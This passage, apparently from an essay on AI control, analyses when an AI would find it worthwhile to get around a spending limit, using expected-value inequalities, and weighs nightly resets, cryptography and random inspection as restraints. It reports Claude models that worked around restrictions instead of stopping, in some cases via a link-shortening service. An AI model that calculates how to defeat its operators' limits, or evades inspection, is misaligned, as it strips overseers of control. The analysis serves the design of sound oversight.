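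The AI may be able to use what it learns to get around other restrictions too. It may also have an innocent reason to learn it, such as repairing the monitoring software for its operators, and then getting the knowledge takes no extra effort.

Designers can make such investments less attractive by ensuring that a breach doesn't last. If one undetected act would remove the spending limit for ten years, the AI would gain 0.01 in total and, with a possible loss of 1, would need only a 99 percent chance of success. If the bank restores the limit every night, the AI has to defeat it 365 times a year, gaining less than 0.000003 each time, and each act needs a chance of success above 99.9997 percent. This helps only if every new attempt carries a new risk, because an AI that has found a completely safe method can repeat it every day.

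### The known cost is only an upper limit

Suppose security engineers calculate that the cheapest way around the limit would cost the AI $50,000, which is five times the gross gain of $10,000. They have shown only that it can get around the limit for $50,000 or less. Arbital's definition of efficiency sets no upper limit on the strategies an agent can consider, so the AI may find a method for $8,000 that no engineer has thought of. To rely on the friction, designers need to know that

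cost + (1 − *p*) × loss ≥ *p* × gain

for every method open to the AI, including methods that nobody has thought of. In other words, they need a lower limit on its costs.

This is a serious objection to relying on friction, because experts can miss methods that take little effort for years, as they did with the ring trick in Go. Existing models already find some of these methods. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that worked around restrictions instead of stopping, in some cases by using a link-shortening service, which presumably took little effort. The real-world impact was minimal.

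An AI may also need more resources than the most efficient human method requires. A person can walk into a bank with a passport, while an AI may have to pay or persuade someone to do it. Designers can't assume this will remain difficult, because the AI may find someone who is easy to persuade.

Physics sets lower limits on time and energy that apply to every method. No message can travel faster than light, and erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. But these limits are too small to discourage an AI from doing anything worth even a fraction of a paperclip to it. A billion billion erasures would need only about 0.003 joules.

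Mathematics can set much stronger limits, but only on certain kinds of attack. If a lock has a random 128-bit password and allows ten attempts, no guesser has more than about a 3 × 10⁻³⁸ chance of opening it. An AI could instead look for a file in which somebody saved the password, or persuade an employee to reveal it. Encryption usually offers weaker assurance even against direct attacks, because nobody has proved that the problems it relies on are hard. A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't be enough, since it would concern the hardest cases, and encryption needs typical cases to be hard.

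Random inspection looks more promising. Suppose that after the AI has acted, the operators use a physical source of randomness to choose one act in 500 for a thorough inspection. The AI can't predict the choice, however intelligent it is. If an inspection always reveals a breach, *p* can't be higher than 99.8 percent, but a breach that would gain the AI 0.001 and risk losing 1 is worthwhile only if *p* is above 99.9 percent. This restraint works even against ways of getting around the limit that the operators haven't imagined.

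It works only if the AI can't tamper with the random choice, deceive the inspectors or avoid the penalty. The operators again have to be confident about every method open to the AI, but they have far less to protect than the whole factory. They also have to inspect more often as the AI's gain from defeating the limit grows. If that gain rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the AI needs only a 99 percent chance of success, and the operators have to inspect at least one act in 101.
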